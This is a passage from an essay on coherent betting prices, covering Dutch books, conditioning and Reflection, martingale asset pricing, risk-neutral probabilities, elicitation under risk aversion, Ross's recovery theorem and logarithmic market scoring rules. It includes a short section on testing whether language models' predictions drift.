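2. She also sells it a ticket that pays 10 cents if the barometer falls, for 5 cents.
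3. If the barometer falls, she buys a ticket on rain from the agent this evening for 50 cents.

| The bettor's gain | Barometer falls, rain | Barometer falls, no rain | Barometer doesn't fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Called-off bet, sold at 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.60 | 0 |
| 10-cent ticket on F, sold at 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Ticket on rain, bought at 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | no trade |
| Total | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

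If the barometer falls, she has sold a rain ticket for 60 cents and bought an identical one for 50. The second trade gives up half of that profit in exchange for 5 cents if the barometer doesn't fall. Her guaranteed profit is the gap between the two prices multiplied by the probability of F, here 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 cents. If the agent planned to price rain at 0.7 instead, she would buy the called-off bet this morning and sell the rain ticket this evening, but she would still sell the agent the ticket on F. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) works through a case of this kind, in which the agent sells a bet for 50 cents and later buys it back for 60. The condition has a probability of 0.2, so the agent loses 2 cents.

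An agent that conditions is safe from all such strategies if its morning prices are coherent. Skyrms (1993) explains in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* that buying a bet on rain this evening at the conditional price has the same result as buying the called-off bet this morning. The bettor therefore gains nothing by waiting, and coherent morning prices don't allow a Dutch book.

### The martingale form of the theorem

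Finance has a more general version of this result. The discounted price of a claim is its price divided by what a dollar lent at the start would have grown to by then. A martingale is a sequence of prices in which today's price equals the expectation of tomorrow's. Harrison and Pliska proved that a market with finitely many states and trading dates has no arbitrage exactly when some probability distribution gives every state a positive probability and makes all discounted prices martingales. According to *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, Robert Dalang, Andrew Morton and Walter Willinger extended this in 1990 to infinitely many states, still with finitely many dates.

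The share from the one-period market cost 20 dollars and rose to 36 or fell to 12, with interest at 8 percent. Discounted, these values are 33.33 and 11.11. If the probability of a rise is 0.4, their average is 20, as a martingale requires. In a second period, the share again gains 80 percent or loses 40 percent. A ticket that pays 1 dollar if the share rises both times should cost 0.4 × 0.4 / 1.08², or 13.7 cents.

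No fixed holding of the share and the loan pays the same as this ticket. But a trader can copy it by changing her holdings halfway through:

- She starts with 13.7 cents, borrows 17.1 cents and buys 0.0154 of a share.
- If the share falls, it is worth just enough to repay the loan, and she stops with nothing.
- If it rises, she has 37.0 cents after repaying the loan. This is the price of a one-period ticket on a second rise, which she can build as before.

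Actuaries had for centuries priced claims by taking expectations. Black, Scholes and Merton introduced to option pricing the idea of copying a claim by repeated trading.

The proof for finitely many states applies the one-period theorem at each point where traders can act. If none of these points allows arbitrage, each has its own fitting probabilities, and multiplying them along a path gives the path's probability. Conversely, if prices are martingales, every trade at every date has an expected profit of zero, so the one-period argument again rules out arbitrage.

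The theorem is another way to reach Lewis's result. Suppose the agent prices rain at 0.45 this morning, gives the barometer a 0.5 chance of falling, and will price rain at 0.3 this evening if it doesn't fall. If the agent conditions, it will quote 0.6 after a fall, so its expected evening price is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, the same as this morning's. If it plans to quote 0.5 after a fall instead, the expected evening price is only 0.40. A bettor can then sell the agent a rain ticket for 45 cents, spend 10 cents on a fifth of a ticket on the barometer falling, and buy the rain ticket back this evening. If the barometer falls, she collects 20 cents and pays 50 for the rain ticket, and if it doesn't, she collects nothing and pays 30, so she keeps 5 cents either way.

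An agent's price for rain can pass the check while its price for another claim fails. Suppose the agent plans to price rain this evening at 50 cents if the barometer falls and 40 cents otherwise. Its expected evening price is 45 cents, which matches this morning's price, so rain passes. But this morning it also sells tickets on "E and F" (rain and a falling barometer) for 30 cents. This evening those tickets will be worth 50 cents if the barometer falls and nothing otherwise, an average of 25 cents. If the agent will be certain this evening whether the barometer fell, only conditioning makes every claim pass.

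### Present belief and expected future belief

In the early 1980s, the statistician Michael Goldstein and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar requirement for beliefs, which van Fraassen called Reflection. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* states it roughly as the rule that an agent's present credence (degree of belief) in a proposition should equal its expected future credence. Van Fraassen's own, stricter version says that if the agent supposes it will later give A a probability of r, its present probability for A on that supposition should also be r. A bettor can exploit violations with Lewis's trades, using "the agent will price A at r" in place of the falling barometer.

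The asset-pricing theorem is less demanding than reflection, because it needs only some probability under which prices are martingales, while reflection uses the agent's own. In the earlier business example, a manager thought the share equally likely to rise or fall. By her estimate its expected discounted price is 22.22 dollars, although it costs 20 today, and nobody can make a riskless profit from that difference. The agent with the barometer has less freedom because it will buy or sell tickets on F at 0.5. This fixes the probability that the bettor can use, whatever the agent privately thinks about the barometer.

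Following Reflection also seems to be a mistake in some cases. In Talbott's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman eats spaghetti one night in ten. She is almost certain that she had it last night, but in a year she will have forgotten and will give it a probability of 0.1. A bettor who knew this could sell her a ticket that pays $1 if she had spaghetti last night for 99 cents, then buy it back a year later for 10 cents. She still has no reason today to doubt what she ate last night. In Christensen's example, someone has taken a drug that will soon convince him he can fly, but he shouldn't believe it now.

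Some philosophers have tried to reject Reflection while keeping Lewis's argument. Briggs thinks breaking the rule of conditioning is inconsistent, while breaking Reflection may show only that an agent distrusts its future self. Anna Mahtani replies that Briggs's test counts some cases of mere self-doubt as inconsistent. It seems more useful to ask why the agent expects its price to change. In both examples, forgetting or a drug causes the expected change, so the later price is no better informed than the present one. If an agent expects to learn and still expects its price to rise on average, it has evidence that it isn't using now.

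### What the bettor needs to know

Lewis's bettor has to choose her morning trades before the barometer moves, so if she doesn't know whether the agent will quote 0.5 or 0.7 after a fall, she can't tell which side to take. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with noticing in 1967 that new beliefs not reached by conditioning are still safe from a Dutch book if they are probabilities. The argument therefore applies to plans. An agent that had no plan and quotes 0.5 this evening hasn't given anyone a guaranteed profit.

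The bettor can still profit if the agent is unsure it will follow its plan. Suppose the agent thinks that if the barometer falls, there is an 80 percent chance that the agent will quote 0.5, and that whether it does so has no bearing on whether it will rain. The bettor makes the same trades with F replaced by "the barometer falls and the agent quotes 0.5". This event has a probability of 0.4, so she is sure of 4 cents. These trades require the agent to have a definite probability for its own change of mind, and nothing in the argument shows that it must have one.

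Patrick Maher objected that a sensible agent would see the loss coming and refuse to bet this morning. Skyrms answers that refusing doesn't help, because if the barometer falls, the bettor can still come back and offer 50 cents for a rain ticket, which the agent will by then think fair. Judged by the agent's morning beliefs, that ticket is worth 60 cents, so the agent expects to lose 10 cents with probability 0.5, which is as bad as the sure loss of 5 cents. If the bettor adds a tiny premium to every trade, the agent even prefers the sure loss, because it collects more premiums. The bettor's offer is credible, since a bettor who shares the agent's morning beliefs and conditions on F is glad to buy at 50 cents. Skyrms agrees with Maher that avoiding such losses doesn't override every other consideration, and that an agent need not have an updating rule at all.

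The bettor and the agent must also agree on what the agent might learn. Suppose someone tosses two coins and reports truthfully that at least one landed heads. The agent thinks the three remaining outcomes equally likely, so it prices a $1 ticket on "both heads" at 33 cents. Tomorrow it will learn either that the first coin landed heads or that the second did. If it conditions on whichever it learns, it will price the ticket at 50 cents either way, so a bettor can buy the ticket today for 33 cents and sell it tomorrow for 50.

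The two possible lessons overlap, because both are true when both coins landed heads. Dmitri Gallow showed that agents who condition on overlapping evidence can be exploited in this way. The agent here would be safe if it conditioned on being told about the first coin. If the person chooses at random which coin to mention when both are heads, the price stays at 1/3. So the advice to condition on what you learn is incomplete without a list of possible lessons of which exactly one will occur.

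### Christensen's objection and Jeffrey's rule

David Christensen accepts that bettors can exploit these plans but doubts that this reveals a fault. If a husband and wife disagree about the chance of rain, a bettor can buy a bet on rain from one and sell it to the other for a sure profit. The couple loses money, but neither spouse is irrational. Christensen asks why one person's beliefs this morning and this evening should have to fit together any better than two people's beliefs do.

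One answer is that the agent holds its present beliefs and its plan at the same time. This morning, it both values rain at 0.6 on the condition that the barometer falls and intends to sell at 0.5 on that same condition. The couple has no such joint plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia still finds this less like a contradiction than pricing rain and no rain at 0.6 each, because the 0.5 is a price the agent will adopt later and isn't part of what it believes now. Whether or not the mismatch is a contradiction, an agent that has to trade at both times from one account has a strong practical reason to avoid it. A couple with a joint bank account has the same reason to quote strangers a single price, though they can still disagree about the weather.

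Another objection is that an agent may learn something without becoming certain of any proposition, as when it glimpses the barometer in poor light. For this case, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that the agent keep its conditional probabilities and average them using its new probabilities for the barometer reading as weights. If the glimpse raises the probability of F from 0.5 to 0.8, the price of rain becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. If the glimpse lowers the probability of F to 0.2, the price becomes 0.36. When the two outcomes are equally likely, the average price is 0.45, the same as before the glimpse, so the price of rain is still a martingale even though the agent never becomes certain about the barometer.

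Brad Armendt constructed a Dutch book against agents who plan to break Jeffrey's rule, and Skyrms showed that agents who follow it are safe from one, again assuming that the possible lessons don't overlap. Jeffrey allowed that an experience might change the conditional probabilities too. He called his general view radical probabilism, and the AI researcher Abram Demski defends it in an essay of that name. On this view, conditioning is one way to keep prices from drifting predictably, suited to the special case where the agent becomes certain of something.

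### Do language models' predictions drift?

A language model writing a list of answers can read its earlier answers, so its predictions for the next answer may change as the list grows. In 2024, Fabian Falck and colleagues tested whether such predictions are martingales, using artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. They found violations and concluded that language models don't in general learn by conditioning. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with ordinary multiple-choice questions.

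They gave each question to a small open model, either Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-3-7B, and told it to write a long list of single-letter answers, each drawn at random according to the model's estimate of how likely each option was. Before each letter, they read off the exact probabilities the model gave to the options. If these probabilities form a martingale, the probability of B for the next letter equals the expected probability of B several letters later.

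On a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five letters and then settled, although the model learned nothing new about the question. If its probabilities were prices for claims such as "B is the right answer", a bettor could buy the options that tend to rise and protect herself with tickets on the letters in between, as she did with the barometer. But the prompt also told the model to ignore its earlier answers, and a model that obeyed would never change its probabilities. The test therefore partly measures how well a model follows instructions.

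Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways. First, they asked the question separately up to five times and put those "seed" answers at the start of the list. Second, they fine-tuned each model, training it a little further so that its prediction for one position in the list moved towards its prediction for a position up to six letters later. This training didn't require the correct answers. They also proved that if all these predictions match closely enough, the probabilities are approximately a martingale. On 50 questions from three benchmarks, fine-tuning reduced the drift in both models, and adding seed answers reduced it further.

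The effect on answer quality was less consistent. In these results for Llama, calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's confidence and how often it was right. TinyMMLU is a set of 100 exam questions.

| Method | CommonsenseQA: correct | CommonsenseQA: calibration error | TinyMMLU: correct | TinyMMLU: calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One direct question | 78.0% | 10.7 | 61.2% | 24.6 |
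| List, no seeds | 50.0% | 12.7 | 46.0% | 17.6 |
| List, five seeds | 78.0% | 19.7 | 61.2% | 12.8 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 78.0% | 11.4 | 62.3% | 12.3 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0% | 6.7 | 62.2% | 15.7 |

Five seeds made the untuned model's predictions steadier on CommonsenseQA but its calibration worse. With OLMo on TinyMMLU, the untuned model without seeds had the lowest calibration error, at 9.4 points, compared with 14.0 for the fine-tuned model with one seed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a martingale can be badly calibrated. Another approach is to train models towards an outside standard. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites Linlu Qiu and colleagues, who found that language models misapply the rule for conditioning and improve greatly when trained on the predictions of a program that applies it correctly.

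Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures make it hard to accept their claim that a model starts a list away from its "true" belief and then settles into it. Llama got 78 percent of the CommonsenseQA questions right when they asked it directly, but only 50 percent when they used its long lists without seeds. With five seeds, the lists were back at 78 percent, although they argue that seeding leaves the settled belief unchanged on average. The model seems to settle into different distributions depending on how the list begins, and the martingale test can't show which of them, if any, is what the model believes.

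## A risk-averse trader: prices that are not her beliefs

Even a trader with one settled belief can quote prices that differ from it. For example, a homeowner who pays 500 dollars a year to insure against a fire that would cost her 200,000 is paying as if the chance of a fire were 1 in 400. She may think it is 1 in 1,000, and pay the extra because she would badly need the money after a fire. Her price depends on both how likely she thinks a fire is and how much a dollar would be worth to her if it happened.

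### The price of a small bet

Economists describe a risk-averse person by a utility function u, which rises with her wealth but less and less steeply. Her marginal utility u′(w), the value to her of one more dollar when she has w dollars, is therefore higher when she is poorer. She chooses whatever maximizes her expected utility under her own probabilities p(1) to p(m) for the m states.

Suppose she will own w(s) dollars in state s and is thinking of buying a claim that pays a small amount ε in state t, at a price of c per dollar. If we ignore interest, she gives up cε in every state, which lowers her expected utility by about

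cε × [p(1)u′(w(1)) + … + p(m)u′(w(m))].

In state t she also collects ε, which raises her expected utility by about ε × p(t)u′(w(t)). She is indifferent when the two amounts are equal, so her price is

c = p(t)u′(w(t)) / [p(1)u′(w(1)) + … + p(m)u′(w(m))].

This is her risk-neutral probability for state t, an interpretation Nau and McCardle credit to a 1967 publication by the economist Avraham Beja. The denominator is the same for every state, so her prices are proportional to her own probability times her marginal utility. The prices add up to 1 and none is negative, so she is coherent. They equal her own probabilities only if an extra dollar is worth the same to her in every state she thinks possible.

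Suppose a trader has logarithmic utility, so her marginal utility u′(w) is 1/w, and a dollar is worth twice as much to her when she has half as much money. She thinks rain and no rain are equally likely, and she will have 100 dollars if it rains and 200 if it doesn't.

| | Rain | No rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her own probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Her wealth | 100 | 200 |
| Her marginal utility | 0.010 | 0.005 |
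| Probability × marginal utility | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| Her price | 2/3 | 1/3 |

She will pay up to 67 cents for a small ticket that she thinks is worth 50 cents on average. The extra 17 cents are an insurance premium. The seller makes no riskless profit, because he loses 33 cents if it rains.

Now take another trader with logarithmic utility who will own 150 dollars whatever the weather and believes that rain has a probability of 2/3. She also quotes 2/3. Someone who sees only the tickets can't tell the two traders apart, even if the bets are larger, because both would buy or sell the same number at any given price. If tickets on rain cost 50 cents, for example, each trader buys 100. The first buys them to even out her wealth, and ends up with 150 dollars whether or not it rains. The second is betting on rain, and ends up with 200 dollars if it rains and 100 if it doesn't.

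An observer could tell the two traders apart with some all-or-nothing offers. One such offer is a bet that wins 100 dollars if it rains and loses 100 if it doesn't. The first trader is indifferent to it because it would swap her two levels of wealth, while the second trader refuses it. But the observer can't infer their beliefs from this without knowing their utility functions.

The formula also accounts for the manager in the earlier business example, who thought the two states equally likely although the risk-neutral probability of the good state was 0.4. If she is content with the shares she holds, a dollar must be worth 1.5 times as much to her in the bad state as in the good one. She can therefore expect the share to return more than a riskless loan and still not want to buy more. Chen and Kay give the general rule that an asset must offer a higher expected return if it pays least when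 an extra dollar is most valuable.

### Asking for the probability in other ways

An interviewer usually can't avoid the problem by not using bets, as Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed in 1988. Their paper, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, compares lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. With all three, an expert's answer can depend on her utility function and on what else she stands to gain or lose from the event.

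In the lottery method, the expert chooses between a prize if it rains and the same prize with a known chance, such as a draw from numbered balls. The interviewer adjusts the chance until the expert has no preference. If she has no other stake in the weather, the value of the prize cancels out and the chance equals her belief, whatever her utility function. The trader does have a stake, because she has 100 dollars if it rains and 200 if it doesn't. For her, a prize that arrives when it rains is worth more than one that arrives at random. She will answer 2/3 for a very small prize and 0.63 for a prize of 100 dollars, although her belief is 0.5.

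A scoring rule pays a forecaster based on how close her stated probability was to the outcome. For example, it might fine her 50(1 − r)² dollars if it rains and 50r² if it doesn't, where r is her stated probability of rain. A forecaster who cares only about the average fine does best by stating her real belief. One with logarithmic utility, 100 dollars in either weather and a belief of 0.8 will state about 0.75, because the large fine for a confident mistake would hurt her disproportionately. Making the fines very small removes this distortion, but the trader who has 100 or 200 dollars depending on the weather will state 2/3 however small the fines are.

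Promissory notes, which pay out if an event happens, are much like de Finetti's tickets. A trader with logarithmic utility, 100 dollars whether or not it rains, and a belief of 0.5 in rain would pay at most 38 dollars for a note that pays 100 dollars if it rains. Kadane and colleagues state that notes and scoring rules reveal a risk-averse expert's belief only in the limit of small payoffs, and only if she has no other stake in the event. De Finetti's advice to keep the stakes small therefore addresses only the first condition.

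The other half is harder to avoid because, as Nau and McCardle point out, people often want someone's opinion on events in which she already has money or a reputation at stake. An engineer knows more than most people about whether her bridge will need repairs, and she also has more to lose if it does. To correct her answer for that stake, the interviewer would have to know her utility function and her wealth in each state.

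### A market in which everyone quotes the same price

Trading makes the traders' beliefs even harder to see. Suppose Carla and David each have 100 dollars whatever the weather, and both have logarithmic utility. Carla gives rain a probability of 0.8 and David gives it 0.2, so at first they quote 80 cents and 20 cents for a ticket. Carla then buys 120 tickets from David at 50 cents each. She will have 160 dollars if it rains and 40 if it doesn't, and David will have the reverse.

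Carla's probability times her marginal utility is 0.8/160 for rain and 0.2/40 for no rain. Both are 0.005, so she now quotes 50 cents. David's two numbers are also equal, so he quotes 50 cents too. Neither wants to trade further, although neither believes the chance of rain is 50 percent.

The same thing happens with any number of traders and states. If two traders price a ticket differently, one can sell it to the other at a price in between, and both will be better off. A market has cleared when no such trades are left. In a complete market, traders can buy a ticket on every state, so once it clears they all have the same risk-neutral probabilities, whatever each of them believes. Nau and McCardle trace this result to Robert Wilson's 1968 work on syndicates and a 1965 lecture by Jacques Drèze.

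In real markets, trading brings people's quotes closer together but rarely makes them all equal, because trading costs money and many states have no ticket. Nau and McCardle add that most people don't have a definite price for everything. If they did, every chance meeting would set off a round of bartering and gambling.

A change in someone's quote is also hard to interpret. Carla's quote fell from 80 cents to 50 although she learned nothing about the weather. It would have fallen by the same amount if, instead of trading, she had read a forecast that lowered her belief to 0.5. Nau and McCardle conclude that "learning would be indistinguishable from hedging", where hedging covers any trade that moves wealth between states. They think even the trader herself might find it hard to tell the two apart. Their conclusion is convincing if we see only the quotes, but someone who also saw the 120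 tickets change hands would have good reason to think Carla hadn't changed her mind.

The martingale test of learning has the same problem. The trader who pays 67 cents for a ticket on rain thinks it is equally likely to be worth a dollar or nothing by tomorrow, so she expects its price to fall by 17 cents on average. She accepts that expected loss because the ticket insures her against rain, but an observer who took her prices for beliefs would think she was ignoring evidence she already had.

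### Does anyone need the belief by itself?

Kadane and Winkler found the result about cleared markets "startling and unreasonable". It means that someone who asks Carla for her probability of rain gets a number that depends on what David believes and how much money he has. Nau and McCardle see nothing wrong with this. They argue that separating beliefs from preferences is useful for thinking about a trader but unnecessary for describing what she will do. They think a cleared market is the best place to measure her, because she has backed her opinions with actual trades there.

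Nau and McCardle compare trading to thermodynamics. Physicists can't measure a system's entropy directly, but they can measure its temperature, which depends on how entropy changes with energy. Expected utility corresponds to entropy, and wealth to energy. Heat flows between two objects until their temperatures are equal, and traders exchange wealth in each state until their risk-neutral probabilities are equal. Nau and McCardle admit that the comparison is imperfect, because one object's entropy can fall as long as the total increases, but a trader won't trade unless her own expected utility increases.

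Their example of the company with a licence to delay building a plant is a better one. They give the manager the utility function 1 − exp(−x/200), where x is her wealth next year. If she thinks the states equally likely and has no other risks, she will buy 3.38 shares, which make her about 81 dollars richer in the good state than in the bad one. With the licence, which pays only in the good state, she needs 0.56 shares to reach the same position. The licence replaces the other 2.82, so she values it at the same 25.07 dollars as before. A more optimistic manager would hold more shares but put the same value on the licence.

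Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reached a similar conclusion in 2012, arguing that policymakers would do better to base their outlook on risk-neutral probabilities (quoted in Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, *Misspecified Recovery*, 2014). These probabilities give extra weight to the states in which people would most want another dollar, and a central bank may have reason to do the same.

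This defence works for decisions that the trader can hedge in the market, or that affect people who value money in each state as the market does. It doesn't help a festival organiser who wants to know whether it will rain but can't buy tickets on the weather. If he asks the trader who owns 100 or 200 dollars, he wants her probability, 0.5, and her price of 2/3 would mislead him. Nau and McCardle show that a theory of trading doesn't need her probability, but this leaves open whether she has one and how he could learn it.

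### When the value of money depends on the state

So far, a dollar has been worth more in the rain only because the trader was poorer then. An observer who knew her wealth and her utility function could divide out the marginal utilities and find her belief. But the state itself may change what a dollar is worth to her, as illness might even if her wealth stayed the same. Economists call this state-dependent utility and write a separate function u(s, w) for each state s.

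Her expected utility is then the sum of p(s)u(s, w(s)) over all states. If we replace her probabilities with any positive probabilities r(s) and multiply her utility in each state by p(s)/r(s), every term in the sum stays the same, so she makes the same choices. For example, a trader who gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values money equally in both states behaves just like one who gives rain a probability of 0.9 but values money nine times as much when it's dry as when it rains.

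Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, who also wrote the example with dollars and euros, examined this problem in 1990. The usual theory of expected utility derives a single belief by assuming that the value of money doesn't depend on the state. That assumption requires choosing a currency. When the exchange rate depends on the state, as in that example, a trader whose utility for dollars is the same in every state has a utility for euros that varies between states, and we can't tell from her choices which currency gives her real probabilities.

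More bets won't solve this problem, because the rescaled version of the trader would accept the same ones. An observer can get further only by assuming something about how she values money.

### Choices from many budgets

In *Savage in the Market*, Echenique and Saito (2015) assume that the trader's utility for money is the same in every state and that she isn't risk-seeking. They also assume that the observer knows everything she will own in each state, and has seen her divide several budgets among the states at different prices. They then work out which sets of choices are consistent with some belief and some utility function of this type.

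If she chooses to own x(s) dollars in state s when a ticket on that state costs c(s), her best choice satisfies

p(s)u′(x(s)) = λc(s),

where λ is the value to her of one more dollar in the budget. The observer knows x and c but not p, u′ or λ. Risk aversion gives him some information about u′, because it can't be higher where she owns more. Suppose tickets on rain cost 60 cents, tickets on no rain cost 40, and she chooses to own more if it rains. An extra dollar is then worth no more to her in the rain, so she must give rain a probability of at least 0.6 to be willing to pay that much for it.

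This is enough to catch some inconsistent traders:

| Budget | Price of rain | Price of no rain | Owns if it rains | Owns if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 56 dollars | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60 | 50 |
| 112 dollars | 0.40 | 0.60 | 100 | 120 |

The first choice requires a probability of rain of at least 0.6. By the same reasoning, the second requires at most 0.4, so no single belief fits both. A trader with state-dependent utility could still make these choices. This trader passes Echenique and Saito's weaker test for such traders, which compares what she owns in a state only with what she owns in that same state under another budget.

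Their test works for any number of states and budgets, and it uses lists of comparisons. Each comparison pairs an amount she owns with a smaller amount she owns, possibly in a different state or under a different budget. A list is balanced if every state and every budget appears as often on the larger side as on the smaller side. When we multiply the equations for a balanced list together, the unknown probabilities and the unknown λ's cancel. Risk aversion then implies that the product of the prices on the larger side can't exceed the product on the smaller side. Echenique and Saito prove that if no balanced list breaks this rule, some belief and some risk-averse utility function explain all the choices. A computer can quickly check whether any balanced list breaks the rule, even though the number of possible lists is unlimited.

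An observer can easily use this kind of data to distinguish the two traders who both quoted 2/3. When tickets on rain cost 50 cents, the first trader chooses to own 150 dollars in both states. An extra dollar is then worth the same to her in each state, so the ratio of the prices equals the ratio of her probabilities, and her probability of rain must be 0.5. The second trader chooses equal wealth only when tickets cost 2/3 of a dollar. The observer needs to see the traders' total wealth to make this distinction, but in practice he may see only their tickets.

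A trader's choices from a few budgets usually limit what her belief could be without determining it. They may not even show that she has a single belief. Echenique and Saito prove that with two states and two budgets, any choices a risk-averse trader would make under maxmin expected utility could also come from a trader with one probability. Maxmin expected utility ranks options by their lowest expected utility across a set of probabilities. Larger sets of choices can distinguish the two kinds of trader. Any trader who passes the test can still be described as having a different belief and a state-dependent utility.

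People's choices often violate expected utility theory. In laboratory experiments with students and in a survey of the US population, most people's choices fitted some utility function. They also responded to price changes in the direction that expected utility predicts, but not to the degree it requires.

Andrews proposes giving language models the same test by asking them to divide a budget among claims at various prices while playing a fixed role, such as an investor. He found no study that had done this. He also suggests scoring how badly a set of choices fails by how large a gap between amounts we must ignore before the inconsistency disappears. The choices in the table would score 1/6, because we must ignore gaps of up to a sixth of the larger amount. An experimenter can tell a model exactly what it owns in each state, which removes one obstacle to testing people, provided the model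 answers as if this were true. Andrews stresses that a model could pass with any belief and any utility function, including terrible ones. If the role shapes the model's answers, the belief may also reflect the role more than the model.

### Ross's recovery theorem

Prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, imply a higher risk-neutral probability of a 25 percent fall within a month than past returns suggest. Investors may think crashes are more likely than history indicates, or they may be willing to pay a lot for protection. Financial economists want to distinguish these explanations, and *The Recovery Theorem* (Ross, 2015) gives conditions under which they can do so from prices alone.

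Ross assumes that the economy moves among a finite number of states and can eventually get from any one to any other. The observer knows the price, in each current state, of a claim on each possible next state. Each price is the investors' probability of that move multiplied by the value they put on a dollar after it. Ross's main assumption is that this value has the form δh(j)/h(i) for a move from state i to state j, where h is the marginal utility of money in each state and δ is a constant discount for waiting.

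A small example with invented prices shows how the method works.

| Economy this year | Price of 1 dollar if next year is good | Price of 1 dollar if next year is bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Bad | 0.24 | 0.54 |

Let z be the value of a dollar in a good year divided by its value in a bad year. Dividing each price by the value of a dollar after the move gives the probabilities. From a good year, they are 0.72/δ for another good year and 0.27z/δ for a bad one. From a bad year, they are 0.24/(zδ) for a good year and 0.54/δ for another bad one. Each pair has to add up to 1, so

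0.72 + 0.27z = δ and 0.24/z + 0.54 = δ.

The only positive solution is z = 2/3 and δ = 0.9. A dollar is therefore worth 1.5 times as much in a bad year as in a good one, and the chance that a bad year follows a good one is 0.27 × (2/3)/0.9, or 0.2. The risk-neutral probability of the same move is higher, at 0.27/0.99, or about 0.27. With more states, the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices, still guarantees exactly one positive solution.

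The method uses interest rates to infer risk aversion. In the example, the riskless rate is 1 percent in a good year and 28 percent in a bad one. Ross proves that if the rate is the same in every state, the recovered probabilities are the risk-neutral ones, as if investors didn't mind risk. He calls this result strange and explains that it depends on the economy having a finite number of states that it keeps returning to.

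Borovička and colleagues object to Ross's assumption that the value of a dollar depends only on the current state, apart from a discount for waiting. Without this assumption, anyone can change the probabilities and adjust the values to match, much as with state-dependent utility. But it implies that if the economy goes from good to bad and back to good, a dollar is worth what it would have been after two years without a recession. That can't be right if a recession leaves people permanently poorer.

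Investors in the example would produce the same prices if they actually gave a bad year after a good one a probability of only 0.1, but valued a dollar in that bad year at 2.70 dollars today and a dollar in another good year at 0.80. With δ still at 0.9 and a standard utility function with a risk aversion of 5, these values could arise in an economy where consumption falls by 20 percent when a recession starts and regains only 8 percent when it ends. Ross's equations use only the prices, so they would still give a probability of 0.2.

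Borovička and colleagues show that the recovered probabilities then include an adjustment for long-term risk. The same happens, even without permanent losses, if investors care about news of the distant future for its own sake. If investors are sufficiently averse to risk, the method overstates the probability of states with poor long-term prospects. Borovička and colleagues argue from evidence on asset prices that the recovered distribution would differ substantially from the actual one, and that confusing the two could badly distort estimates of investors' risk aversion.

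Economists can avoid Ross's assumption by supposing that investors' beliefs match historical frequencies and attributing the rest of each price to risk. But this assumes what investors believe instead of inferring it. When Ross's assumption holds, his method allows their forecast to differ from history. In his leading case, however, the forecast is that of a single imaginary investor who represents the whole market. Real investors can quote identical prices while disagreeing as much as Carla and David do, and the recovered forecast need not match what any of them believes.

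## An automated market maker: prediction markets that price without arbitrage

An automated market maker is a program that takes the other side of every trade and calculates its prices from the number of claims it has sold so far. It has no belief behind its prices, whereas Carla and David each had one, even though their prices didn't reveal it. Sponsors use these programs to run prediction markets, where people bet on future events and onlookers read the prices as forecasts. With a suitable formula, the prices never allow a Dutch book, and the sponsor knows the maximum loss in advance.

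### Hanson's scoring rule

An ordinary betting market needs two people who want to bet on the same event at the same time. If one person knows something that everyone else knows they don't, nobody will bet against her, and the price never reflects what she knows. A scoring rule, which pays for accuracy, works with one person, but several forecasters will give several different answers. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) combined the two methods.

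In his design, the market always displays a probability for each outcome, and anyone can replace these numbers with her own. She receives the score for her numbers minus the score for the numbers she replaced. In the logarithmic version, if outcome i happens, she receives

b ln(her probability of i / the previous probability of i),

and pays if this is negative. The sponsor chooses b. Since each trader in effect pays off the one before, the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people trade. If there are n outcomes and each starts at 1/n, he loses most when the last trader gives the correct outcome a probability of 1, and he then pays b ln n.

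The same rule can work by selling tickets that pay 1 dollar each. Let q(i) be the number of tickets on outcome i that traders hold. The program keeps track of a cost function,

C(q) = b ln[exp(q(1)/b) + … + exp(q(n)/b)],

and charges each trader the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price per ticket of a very small purchase is the derivative of C:

p(i) = exp(q(i)/b) / [exp(q(1)/b) + … + exp(q(n)/b)].

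Suppose the market is about rain, b is 100, and tickets on rain and no rain both start at 50 cents. A trader who wants to move the price of rain to 70 cents has to buy 100 ln(0.7/0.3) = 84.73 rain tickets. They cost her $51.08 in total, or about 60 cents each, because the price rises as she buys. If it rains, she collects $84.73, for a profit of $33.65. If it doesn't, she loses her $51.08. The scoring formula gives the same results, since 100 ln(0.7/0.5) = 33.65 and 100 ln(0.3/0.5) = −51.08.

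If she believes that rain has a probability of 0.7, this is the best place for her to stop:

| Price she stops at | Tickets | Cost | Gain if it rains | Her expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 40.55 | 22.31 | 18.23 | 6.07 |
| 0.70 | 84.73 | 51.08 | 33.65 | 8.23 |
| 0.80 | 138.63 | 91.63 | 47.00 | 5.41 |

This assumes that she cares only about her average profit. A risk-averse trader would stop sooner, and one whose other finances depend on the weather might trade in the wrong direction. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, acknowledges Kadane and Winkler's result but replies that simple scoring rules have worked well in practice, such as in weather forecasting.

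The sponsor of this market can lose at most 100 ln 2, or 69.31 dollars. If he set b to 1,000, a trader would need to buy 847 tickets to move the price to 70 cents, so small bets would hardly affect it, but the sponsor could lose up to 693 dollars.

### Why the prices add up to 1

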